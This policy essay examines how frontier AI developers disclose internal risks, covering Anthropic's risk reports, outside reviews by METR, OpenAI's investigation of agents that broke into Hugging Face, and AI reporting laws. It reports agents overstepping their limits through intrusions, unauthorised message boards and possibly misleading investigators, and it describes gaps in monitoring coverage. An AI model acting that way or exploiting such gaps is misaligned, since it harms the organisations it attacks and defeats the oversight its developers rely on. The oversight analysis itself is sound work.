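Some of the disclosures resemble the researcher's memo. One automated monitor read the output of models running in the most common agent software. Another, which also had access to the instructions, checked a quarter of the potentially consequential actions in common coding tools. Anthropic sampled only 0.2% of most other internal traffic that showed signs of tool use, and staff read about 50 records a week. Anthropic conceded that a model that understood its situation well enough could in principle predict some of the gaps, and that there were simple ways to turn the monitoring off. It also described a case in which unmonitored and unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources.

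Mowshowitz was sceptical of such reports but changed his mind because Anthropic was revealing alarming facts it didn't have to disclose. He was less impressed by its reasoning. For instance, Anthropic argued that a seriously misaligned model would probably reveal itself, but it had not noticed its own models breaking into real websites until a later review. Mowshowitz had expected stronger arguments, so he became slightly less confident that the risk was low. Readers can judge the arguments this way only if the company publishes its evidence along with its rating.

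Anthropic redacts the reports itself. Its policy says it may do so for legal reasons, to protect intellectual property, public safety or privacy, or for other reasons. It has to disclose every redaction and tries to justify each one briefly. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted version, so some of them could object if the public version misled people. The policy also provides for outside review in some circumstances.

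The cuts can be large. The contents page of the February report, the first under the policy, lists an appendix that Anthropic removed entirely, including its title. In an April update on Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it had withheld commercially sensitive text where it saw too little public benefit to justify publication. That test is sensible, but Anthropic itself judges the public benefit. The Next Web reports that in August the company disclosed that contractors had had 133 million exchanges with its models without the filters against biological weapons, but redacted another incident.

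The reports also have gaps besides the redactions. Anthropic assesses the misalignment risk from its present models but not from the ones it expects to build next, and Mowshowitz found it odd that hacking was not among the main dangers. The policy also doesn't require Anthropic to publish objections from its staff. Employees' comments on a draft go to the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company. At Anthropic, the researcher's memo might lead the company to publish a paragraph about a monitoring gap but not her request to stop the tests.

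A congressman ran into the same problem after Anthropic's models broke into three organisations' systems. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office (2026) told the company that it had not fully answered whether anyone, inside or outside, had warned it beforehand. The office also asked whether Anthropic could now affirm that these were the only such incidents. The company disclosed a fourth in September.

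GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, welcomes the reports in its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* but points out that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself. METR's objection to the February report shows how much an outside reviewer can add.

### Regular answers about models in internal use

A risk report leaves its authors considerable freedom over what to emphasise. In 2026 Charnock and colleagues proposed a more standardised approach, in which developers would answer a list of questions, grouped into four categories, about every model that does sensitive work inside the company. They would answer at least every 90 days, and sooner if their use of internal models changed significantly.

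*Capabilities.* Developers would report how their internal models differ from the public ones, how well the internal models do on a few tests of AI research and programming, and what share of internal computing they use. Outsiders could then see sudden jumps in ability and judge how fast AI is taking over AI research. But the answers might reveal a new training run to competitors or lead them to speed up their own automation. Charnock and colleagues suggest delaying some details and giving compute figures only in summary. They point out that Anthropic has already published a similarly revealing number, a fourfold average increase in staff productivity with Mythos Preview.

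*Usage.* Developers would disclose what the models do, whether they work unsupervised for seconds or for days, and what proportion of changes to the training system a human expert reviews. This information indicates how much damage a faulty or hostile model could do before anyone noticed, but it could also reveal valuable working methods. Companies may also worry, less respectably, that the public will be shocked by how little humans check. A vague public summary reduces the embarrassment, but regulators who see the details may still be alarmed. Charnock and colleagues argue that developers benefit from this scrutiny in the long run because they can fix a problem before it causes an accident.

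*Mitigations.* Developers would describe their safeguards, explain how they tried to defeat them, and report their models' results on tests for misalignment. Outside experts could then look for weaknesses in the safeguards, but thieves and misaligned models could too. Charnock and colleagues argue that developers can usually describe the training that shapes a model's behaviour safely, but should often share the details of the monitors that catch violations only with regulators and evaluators.

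*Governance* disclosures cover which uses the company forbids, who has access, and how employees report incidents. They let outsiders check whether a company has thought about obvious dangers, such as a model altering its own weights. Anthropic, for example, disclosed that it had set aside 24 hours for alignment tests before using Mythos Preview widely inside the company. But mandatory disclosure may discourage companies from looking for their own failings, and may let a company defend mediocre rules by pointing to a competitor with worse ones.

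Charnock and colleagues would give priority to four questions:

- What worrying behaviour does the company monitor, and how will it respond?
- How do its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public ones?
- Which safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What share of changes to the training system does a human expert review, and how?

The company could answer all four questions truthfully without mentioning the researcher's discovery. It has a monitor, and none of the questions is about what share of the tests the monitor covers. The model in her memo may not count yet, because it is still being tested and may not have started sensitive work for the company. A question about coverage would be easy to add. Anthropic's August report shows that a developer can publish such figures.

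Outsiders will find it hard to verify the answers without access to the models. Charnock and colleagues reply that developers have little incentive to lie, since regulators could later hold a false statement against them. That risk deters outright lies more than it deters vague answers. A statement such as "We use a range of monitoring techniques" is true of almost any developer, and nobody could later prove it false. For now, developers would also decide which answers to publish and which to give only to regulators and evaluators, so the public version might be very general.

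### Announcing a capability when it appears

Ninety days is a long wait if a model has just gained a dangerous capability. Another of Ball and Kokotajlo's measures would require a developer to tell the public when it first observes a major new capability. The developer would describe what the model can do but not how the company achieved it. A government body could publish the announcement without naming the developer.

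Peter Wildeford, a co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer that "the public deserves disclosure closer in time to when the capabilities are noticed". Laboratories and health officials need time to prepare for a model that can explain a new route to a biological weapon, and they may get none if they first hear of this capability from a system card.

This rule leaves little to redact, but an announcement can be dangerous even without the method, because rivals and attackers learn that something is possible and worth attempting. If a company announces that its model can break into a particular kind of bank software, criminals learn which software to study. A broader announcement ("a major advance in hacking") reveals less but is also less useful to the banks. It might be best to brief the people who can defend against the danger before telling everyone else.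 Anthropic and OpenAI did roughly this with the cryptographic weaknesses they announced in December 2026, although the vague public warnings caused confusion.

Hiding the developer's name may not work either, because there are only a handful of frontier developers and reporters would quickly contact them to find out which one it was.

A subtler weakness is that the developer's own safety plan would define which capabilities count as major, and developers can rewrite their plans. Anthropic (2026) changed its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons in May 2026 to better match the danger it had in mind. According to The Next Web, the old threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make such weapons, while the new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. In August, Anthropic disclosed in its risk report that its models might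 give such people significant help but had not reached the new threshold. A disclosure rule might have required an announcement under the old wording, but under the new wording a less forthcoming company could have stayed silent without breaking the rule. A regulator could prevent this by writing the list of capabilities itself.

The researcher's memo would remain private because it concerns a failing safeguard, not a capability. But if the log excerpt showed the model breaking out of its test environment for the first time, the company might have to announce the escape, though it could still leave out that nobody had been monitoring the run.

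### Letting rivals use the model

Documents only describe a model, but a 2026 proposal called internal model transparency would have developers share access to the model itself. Once a company started using a model internally, it would have to let researchers at rival companies use it too. The company would keep the weights on its own computers, as it does when it sells access to customers.

The main purpose of requiring companies to share their internal models is to slow the race to automate AI research. Suppose one company's internal model lets its engineers do two weeks' work in one. The company can use it to build an even better model, and its rivals feel they must do the same. If the company had to share the model, the rivals' engineers would also work twice as fast. The rivals could then spend the money meant for their own coding model on something else, such as better scientific data.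 Being first to automate research would be much less of an advantage, so companies would invest less in it. Companies value this advantage now. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in August 2025, when OpenAI's staff were using Claude's coding tool shortly before the launch of GPT-5.

Sharing would also let outsiders test models that only their developers can now study. The model behind the Hugging Face incident was for internal research only. Safety teams at Anthropic or Google might have found its dangerous behavior before the break-in. The rule could also give third-party evaluators the same access.

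The most serious difficulty is that weaker companies would immediately gain a better tool. AI would probably advance faster in the short term, and having more companies near the frontier would make it harder to agree on a slowdown. The proposal depends on the longer-term effect on investment to outweigh these drawbacks. That effect may be modest, because coding models also earn a great deal of money, and companies would keep building them for the revenue alone.

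A company could technically comply by sharing a weakened version of its model, or by charging rivals an absurd price. The proposal treats these problems as solvable but doesn't solve them. The rule could start in the United States, though Chinese developers would gain some ground. Under a later agreement with China, each country would only have to check that the other's companies were sharing the models those companies' own researchers used, which is simpler than inspecting data centres.

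This rule would not require the company to publish documents, even redacted ones, so the researcher's memo would stay private. Rivals might independently discover the behaviour in the log that worried her, but only after the company had finished testing the model and begun using it. They could not know that the monitor had missed the earlier runs.

### Opening the research itself

The most open proposal comes from the AI Futures Project, a research group that Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI. Its AI 2040 plan, published in July 2026, depends on an agreement between the United States and China to limit how fast AI develops. Each government could see how the other used its computing power, and guards and software would protect model weights from foreign spies. Without such an agreement, publishing American research would give it to competitors who published nothing in return.

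The plan describes three ways to carry on AI research under the agreement. Under total research transparency, the plan's preferred option, almost all research becomes public immediately. Under filtered transparency, researchers work inside a secure site with American and Chinese auditors, who write reports on what they find. Both governments must approve these reports, with redactions if necessary, before they leave the site. Under algorithmic security, the strictest option, researchers and auditors stay on site and can't send any information out, because anyone who goes home could carry an algorithm in their head.

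Total research transparency would separate the data centres that run finished models for customers from those where companies develop new ones. The development centres would keep three databases:

- A closed database holds the model weights, some training data and settings, and the numbers that a model computes as it works. Nobody may look inside.
- An open internal database holds everything else, including code, instructions to AI models and the models' written reasoning. Researchers on the site can read it.
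- A public database records whatever enters or leaves the site, including what researchers do on its computers and what outsiders ask to see.

Anyone could request material from the open internal database, or pay to have an AI model search it and write a summary. The public could also buy computing time on the site and run experiments on partially trained models, with the same access as the companies' researchers.

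A limit on outgoing data would protect the weights. The whole site could send out only about one megabyte a second, roughly a long novel every second. People would bid for this capacity at auction, and everything they sent out would also go into the free public database. A thief would need 23 days to remove a two-terabyte model, even if she bought all the capacity and nobody noticed. The limit would hardly delay the theft of a new algorithm, which may take up only a few pages.

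The paper estimates that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak to secret projects under total research transparency, 47% under filtered transparency and 14% under algorithmic security. It calls these figures very rough and says that its writers aren't security experts. The first figure is below 100% partly because some progress consists of large datasets, which are hard to smuggle out.

If the estimates are even roughly right, filtered transparency is a poor way to keep secrets, because nearly half the advances still leak, mostly because people remember them. Full openness would raise that share by another 20 percentage points, but it would let any scientist check whether a company's case for safety is sound. Algorithmic security would keep far more secret, but officials would have to trust a small group of researchers and auditors whose work nobody else could examine.

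The main fear behind this proposal is bad regulation. Officials who want to understand the newest models now have to ask the companies they regulate. Showing the evidence to rival companies as well would help, because they would readily point out each other's recklessness, but they would still share an interest in opposing industry-wide rules. Publication would also let academics and others who don't depend on the companies examine the evidence.

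Openness would also give companies less reason to develop risky techniques. For example, a company might want its models to reason in a form that humans can't read if this made them more capable, even though it would make them harder to monitor. But the company would gain little if rivals could copy the technique immediately. Publishing the training records would also make it much harder for a company or a government to train a secret loyalty into a model.

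However, a secret project could use the published algorithms to catch up with countries keeping the agreement. According to the proposal, keeping algorithms from a determined government is extremely difficult even if they aren't published. Its main protection is to slow the discovery of new algorithms, so that there is less to steal. This defense depends heavily on the agreement holding.

They also worry about safety theatre, in which researchers avoid tests likely to produce an embarrassing result, but they do not fully answer this concern. The Federal Reserve's experience suggests the concern is reasonable.

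The researcher's memo would matter less under this plan. Anyone could search the records of the test runs, compare them with the monitor's records and count the runs the monitor had missed, so the public might discover the gap before she did. However, the records might not show that she had warned her managers or what they had replied. The plan would publish research documents and what staff type into the development centre's computers, but it doesn't specify whether that includes e-mail and chat between employees.

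Of the six proposals, therefore, only total research transparency would routinely release staff's own words, and it might still miss the argument between the researcher and her managers. Safety cases, risk reports, answers about internal models and capability announcements would release only the substance of internal documents, though a risk report could quote from interviews. Sharing a model with rivals would release neither staff's words nor the substance of the documents.

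| Proposal | What others see | When | Who sees it | What stays hidden, and who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety cases (Foundation for American Innovation) | The developer's argument that its models are safe | No fixed date | Everyone | Intellectual property; presumably the developer decides |
| Risk reports (Redwood Research) | Evidence of danger, incidents, staff views and weaknesses | Every three to six months in Anthropic's version | Everyone; reviewers see more | Trade secrets and dangerous details; the developer decides under a published policy, and reviewers comment |
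| Answers about internal models (Charnock and colleagues) | Capabilities, usage, mitigations and governance | Every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change | Everyone gets a summary; regulators and evaluators get details | Sensitive details; the developer decides for now |
| Capability announcements (Foundation for American Innovation) | The fact that a model can do something new and important | When the developer first observes it | Everyone | The method, and possibly the developer's name |
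| Internal model transparency | The working model | From the start of internal use | Researchers at rival companies, possibly evaluators | Weights and all internal documents |
| Total research transparency (AI 2040) | Nearly all code, research documents and records of experiments | Immediately, within the data limit | Everyone | Weights, some training data and some settings, under the rules of the agreement |

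## Can outside reviewers read the internal record on the public's behalf?

Most of these proposals leave redaction to the developer, and readers can't judge the cuts because they can't see what is missing. One remedy is to show the uncut documents to an outside reviewer, who compares them with the public version and publishes a verdict on whether that version is fair, without revealing secrets. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives roughly this justification for granting evaluators access. The company wants to be publicly accountable, but some of the relevant information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive.

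Outside review lets the public trust a reviewer instead of the company. How much trust the reviewer's verdict deserves depends on what she may read, which employees may speak to her, who approves her text, who pays for the review, and what happens when the company refuses a request.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR first reviewed an Anthropic risk report in October 2025, when the company was piloting its report on sabotage. METR (2025) read drafts with and without the redactions, then asked for more evidence, which Anthropic supplied in writing and in conversation. Both organisations revised their documents several times. METR found the redactions justified on balance. Anthropic said that working with METR had also sped up some changes in its practices, so a review can be useful even before the report is published.

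The next report covered the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) assessed the redactions on four criteria, including how much Anthropic had cut and whether METR agreed with the company's public reasons for the cuts. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists the private evidence METR saw for that assessment: five passages missing from the public version, answers to more than two dozen questions, and a draft of an internal review of the report. Outsiders seldom see how a company's own staff criticise its safety argument. METR (2026) reviewed the version of 11 February and then one of 3 March, and published both reviews with an account of how they differed.

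In May 2026 METR reviewed the research-automation section of Anthropic's February risk report. METR (2026) expected the company to revise the public text, and published an updated review covering the planned changes alongside the original. Anthropic had requested no specific redactions in that section, but it had left out some non-public evidence, and METR did not judge whether the omission was appropriate. This is a weakness in reviews that concentrate on redactions. Readers can see where text has been redacted, but if a company never mentions the researcher's memo about unmonitored tests, they have no sign that anything is missing.

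METR had much more access for two documents it published on 5 November. For one of them, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it read a private version of the August report and extensive other data. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed the early warning threshold.

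The other document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), assesses how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

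Anthropic's reason is good, because a public account of how to automate AI research might speed up the race that worries METR. But METR also reported that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very unsure what to make of it. Other experts might have read it differently, but they can't see it. Even so, NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the assessment raised concern about how close companies are to having AI build more powerful AI by itself, and that some people in the field called for new regulation.

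### Six days inside OpenAI

A reviewer of a risk report looks for flaws in the company's argument, but after an accident there may be no argument to review, and the investigator has to work out what happened. On 28 July 2026, soon after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, METR proposed a procedure for such cases. According to the technology news site The Decoder, METR wanted companies to log incidents systematically and open the most serious to deeper investigation. METR and OpenAI agreed on terms for the Hugging Face case the next day.

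METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes those terms in unusual detail. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could ask for data, but they could not search the company's systems themselves or run the main model involved. OpenAI said it had blocked its own researchers from running that model too.

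The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, mainly about which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why. OpenAI added one about whether the test's design had contributed to the misbehaviour. That is a fair question, though one answer would make the company look better. The two sides ruled out everything else, including how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how much damage the agents had done to security, and whether OpenAI was investigating properly. METR therefore had no mandate to ask whether employees had warned of the danger, and the public learned about the ignored e-mails when The New York Times reported on them a month after METR published.

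METR also agreed not to cover whether the misbehaviour was part of a wider pattern, though it mentioned in a footnote that several researchers had seen the models set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) pressed OpenAI about a wider pattern in a letter of 9 September. The office quoted an OpenAI employee who had told Time magazine that "related incidents have been happening for a while", demanded a list of those incidents, and asked whether OpenAI had withheld any information from METR and Redwood.

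According to METR, OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts of what the agents had done and thought, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR noted in its drafts that this set might be incomplete, OpenAI invited the team back and gave it 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler and broader search. To check the new set, METR randomly sampled 100 messages from the board the agents had used to talk to one another and looked in the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its files accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity.

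A reviewer could use the same technique to find the gap described in the researcher's memo without knowing about the memo. She would need a list of all test runs from the people who manage the company's computers, and the monitor's records from the safety team. She would then pick 100 runs at random from the list and look for each one in the monitor's records. If the monitor had skipped one run in twenty, the chance that her sample included no skipped runs would be 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%. The technique takes little effort, but it works only if the terms of her review let her see both the list and the records.

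OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's report except the general scope and terms of the work. The private version contained more than 100 snippets of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed METR to quote 30 of them, so METR paraphrased the others and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also had part of one agent's name removed to protect intellectual property. It commented on the draft, and METR changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. According to a statement at the top of the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from the cuts noted in the text.

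METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, because three people could not read more than a thousand very long transcripts in six days. They had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the reading. That model had taken part in the incident, and METR could not rule out that it had sometimes misled them.

METR probably depends on the companies more for access than for money. It announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, but it can't investigate a company that won't let it in. METR admitted that it worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction. It stands by its substantive claims. I would trust the report's facts more than its tone. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes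 in the United States, has less reason to be tactful because airlines can't refuse it access.

A reviewer who holds a company's secrets is another target for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, but believes no sensitive information got out. A reviewer can reduce this risk by working on the company's premises and equipment, but the company then controls the computers the reviewer uses.

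### The September pledges

On 12 September, Amodei and Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like" access. An evaluator with such access could notice a problem without having to guess which question would reveal it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the pledges but warned that they might achieve little if evaluators lacked adequate access or resources, or if companies ignored their findings.

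Anthropic acted first, signing an agreement with METR that month to investigate the incidents in which its models had got into other organisations' systems. Anthropic said METR would have eight weeks, with an option to extend, and could read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. It also said its employees would be allowed to share confidential information.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access for more general work. The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six METR researchers got company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can require cuts only in narrow categories set beforehand, such as customer data, legally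 privileged material and details of model architecture, and METR may say whether it thinks a cut is justified. These terms are better for readers than those for the assessment METR published three weeks later, which allowed Anthropic to redact any non-public information.

Anthropic also named the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and said it was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. It says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. By mid-October, Anthropic had done much of what it promised, at least for one evaluator. That same month, OpenAI explained why it had dismissed METR's contact.

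### Three dismissals

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni around 1 October 2026. Korbak was METR's contact, and Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases.

OpenAI said in a statement on 9 October that an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that it could not do its work without a high degree of trust.

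The researchers give three rather different accounts. Korbak said he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but was given no further details. He said talking to METR was his job. In their open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak and colleagues say that the investigation was unprecedented, that "internal policies were being developed in real time", and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood.

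Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning readable to monitors. This work required extensive contact with outsiders. The letter says that board members and top executives knew of the work, that he kept his managers informed, and that he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

According to the letter, Wang's case did not involve outsiders. An executive had given her access to an e-mail account for recruiting, and the IT department failed to remove her access when she asked. She opened a sensitive message by accident, told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access.

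OpenAI has not said publicly which policies the three broke, what information was involved, who received it, or whether other employees had done the same things without punishment. The researchers deny leaking to The Information, a news site that had reported on new model designs whose reasoning would be harder to monitor. They also mention a rumour about a board-level memo that somebody shared, and say that OpenAI never raised it with them. Without the messages, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI punished a serious breach or ordinary work.

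Both sides could be right about the rules. OpenAI may have had a clear policy against giving confidential information to outsiders without permission. But it had invited METR in to read confidential information, and it kept the right to redact non-public facts from the report because it expected METR to learn some. A general policy leaves unclear whether an employee may phone METR in the evening to explain how a dataset was built, or send a screenshot to clear up a misunderstanding. Without a written rule, managers can treat a conversation as collaboration at the time and as a leak two months later. Anthropic's agreement for its own incidents partly addresses this by giving employees permission in advance.

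The letter ends with three recommendations:

- OpenAI should keep its promise to place outside safety auditors inside the company, and should not use the dismissals as a pretext for dropping it.
- It should preserve its ability to monitor frontier models, and neither it nor its rivals should go ahead with developments that reduce this ability further.
- It should support open discussion between its safety researchers and outside experts, and set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

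The last of these would be useful no matter who is right about the dismissals. Clear rules would also protect the company's secrets, because an employee who doesn't know what they're allowed to disclose may reveal too much as easily as stay silent.

### What OpenAI offered in November

OpenAI kept working with the evaluators. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced work with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each on its own subject. Goodfire, for example, will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thought this looked much like contract work. He also relayed a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down.

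The terms are mostly narrower than Anthropic's, as a comparison of three arrangements shows.

| | METR at OpenAI, July–August | METR at Anthropic, from October | Apollo at OpenAI, agreed in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| What reviewers can see | Transcripts and messages that OpenAI supplies | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
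| Whom they can question | Researchers, on request | Staff, whom Anthropic encourages to share information as they would with colleagues | Employees whom OpenAI has approved; others only after telling OpenAI |
| What the company can cut | Any non-public information | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
| What reviewers can say about the cuts | Whether any important ones remain unexplained | Whether they are justified | How they affect the conclusions |

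Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its six weeks inside the company, starting in early December, are "not comparable" to employee-level access. Its staff, whom OpenAI must approve, will see a few models and selected tests of whether models deceive or manipulate people. They can ask OpenAI for more, and Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. It can appeal a refusal or a redaction to OpenAI's executives and to the board's Safety and Security Committee. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs.

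Several researchers told NPR that this falls far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none could read the company's Slack messages. Most of OpenAI's internal warnings and the replies to them would probably be on Slack. Korbak called the September pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

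OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't already approved. Mowshowitz thinks the pilots may well satisfy OpenAI's commitments in a White House accord, but not what Altman promised. He is still glad of them, because OpenAI wasn't forced to let anyone in. Apollo Research had argued in September that meaningful outside testing requires access equivalent to an employee's, and then accepted less. That seems defensible for a first attempt, especially as Apollo insisted on being free to explain the limits of its work.

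OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before the public hears of them. This was one of seven principles for outside assessors that the company published in September (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). The request is reasonable if the period has a fixed end, as it does for software flaws.

If the researcher's company had accepted reviewers on OpenAI's terms, the reviewers could easily have missed her discovery. METR will begin with OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the monitor at her company did cover the big runs. Apollo will see behaviour that the monitors have flagged, which excludes anything in the runs they skip. She could not simply tell Apollo about the gap either, because unless the company had approved her beforehand, Apollo would have to inform it before having a substantive conversation with her. That is a severe restriction,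 though she would know about it before she spoke.

Transluce might find the gap in old test records, but under its agreement it cannot publish results about models that only the company uses. It will still give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, so directors could learn from an outsider what managers had not passed on.

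## What does the law make developers report?

METR, Apollo and Transluce see what a developer has agreed to show them, but a legislature can require disclosure without that agreement. By December 2026, California and the European Union had reporting rules in force, and New York's were due to start within weeks. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *Toward a Federal Framework*, sees signs of a consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. But companies write these frameworks for outsiders, and the laws cover much less of what their staff write to each other.

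### California

California's *SB 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers companies that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Its heaviest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

Nearly all of these duties concern catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

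A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This rule was probably meant for changes like Anthropic's rewording of its threshold for biological and chemical weapons in May 2026. When a large developer releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report, which can be part of a system card. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far third-party evaluators took part. If Google published safety results as late today as it did for Gemini 2.5 Pro, it would probably break the law.

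Release means making the model available to a third party, so a model that only staff use needs no transparency report. Instead, the company must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it tells the office about. Only officials with a specific need to know may read the summaries, and journalists can't obtain them under the state's public records law.

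Companies have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the same office. If people are in imminent danger, companies have 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. The definition of an incident is narrow: the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control counts only if it results in death or injury. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This counts even if nobody is hurt, but only if it happens outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

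OpenAI may therefore have had no duty to report the break-in at Hugging Face. Nobody died, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion, so the duty would depend on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI in the way the law describes. OpenAI would be the first to judge that.

An incident report has to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use. The company doesn't have to say whether anyone on its staff had foreseen the danger. Starting in 2027, the public will get an annual summary with the incidents anonymised and aggregated. If there are only two or three incidents in a year, the summary may reveal little beyond the number.

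SB 53 lets companies redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted information for five years. This rule is useful because an investigator can later check whether the company redacted honestly.

The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Internal warnings can undermine that defense if somebody finds them. For example, an executive who has read an e-mail saying that monitoring doesn't work will find it hard to argue that she reasonably believed it did.

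Only the state's Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the law classes as large, and trivial for OpenAI or Google.

In an early accusation under SB 53, the watchdog group the Midas Project alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards against misalignment that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework required the safeguards only if a model could also act autonomously for long periods, and acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous. Companies write their own frameworks and can make the requirements vague, and SB 53 gives groups like the Midas Project no right to sue.

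### New York

New York's RAISE Act will apply from 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but complained that its broad duties were not specific enough. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the amendments she had agreed with legislators brought it closer to California's law.

The biggest remaining difference is the deadline for reporting an incident, which will be 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. Three days may be too short to establish why a model misbehaved, so the first reports will probably be rough, but officials could at least use them to warn other possible victims. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, puts New York's maximum penalty at $1 million per violation, the same as California's.

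### The European Union

The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A code of practice from July 2025 gives more detail, and developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

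Signatories must send a model report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, by the time they put a model on the European market. They must justify in detail why they consider the remaining risks acceptable, state what would invalidate that reasoning, and describe how they decided to go ahead. The report must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Five samples aren't many, but the company can't choose only flattering ones. SB 53 doesn't require developers to report anything this close to the raw record.

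The deadlines for reporting a serious incident depend on the harm:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights or a model copying out its own
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

The public sees little of what developers report. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only when necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may leave out commercially sensitive material. Officials must keep trade secrets confidential.

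The Commission has stronger powers than California's Attorney General under SB 53. It can demand the documents the Act requires, along with any further information it needs to judge whether a company is complying, and it can test the model itself. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum fine is $600 million.

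An EU official could therefore ask for a particular e-mail, but she would need a reason to suspect that it existed. The Act's duties also mainly concern models that a company puts on the European market. It is less clear how far they cover a research model that a company never releases, like the one that attacked Hugging Face.

### Auditors and the White House accord

In September 2026 California passed two laws about the people who check AI companies. According to Lau and colleagues, SB 813 sets up a system for certifying independent evaluators, and AB 1405 sets up one for registering AI auditors. Certification could help a regulator or an investor tell a serious reviewer from a consultant who favors the company, but it doesn't by itself give the reviewer a right to see any of the company's information.

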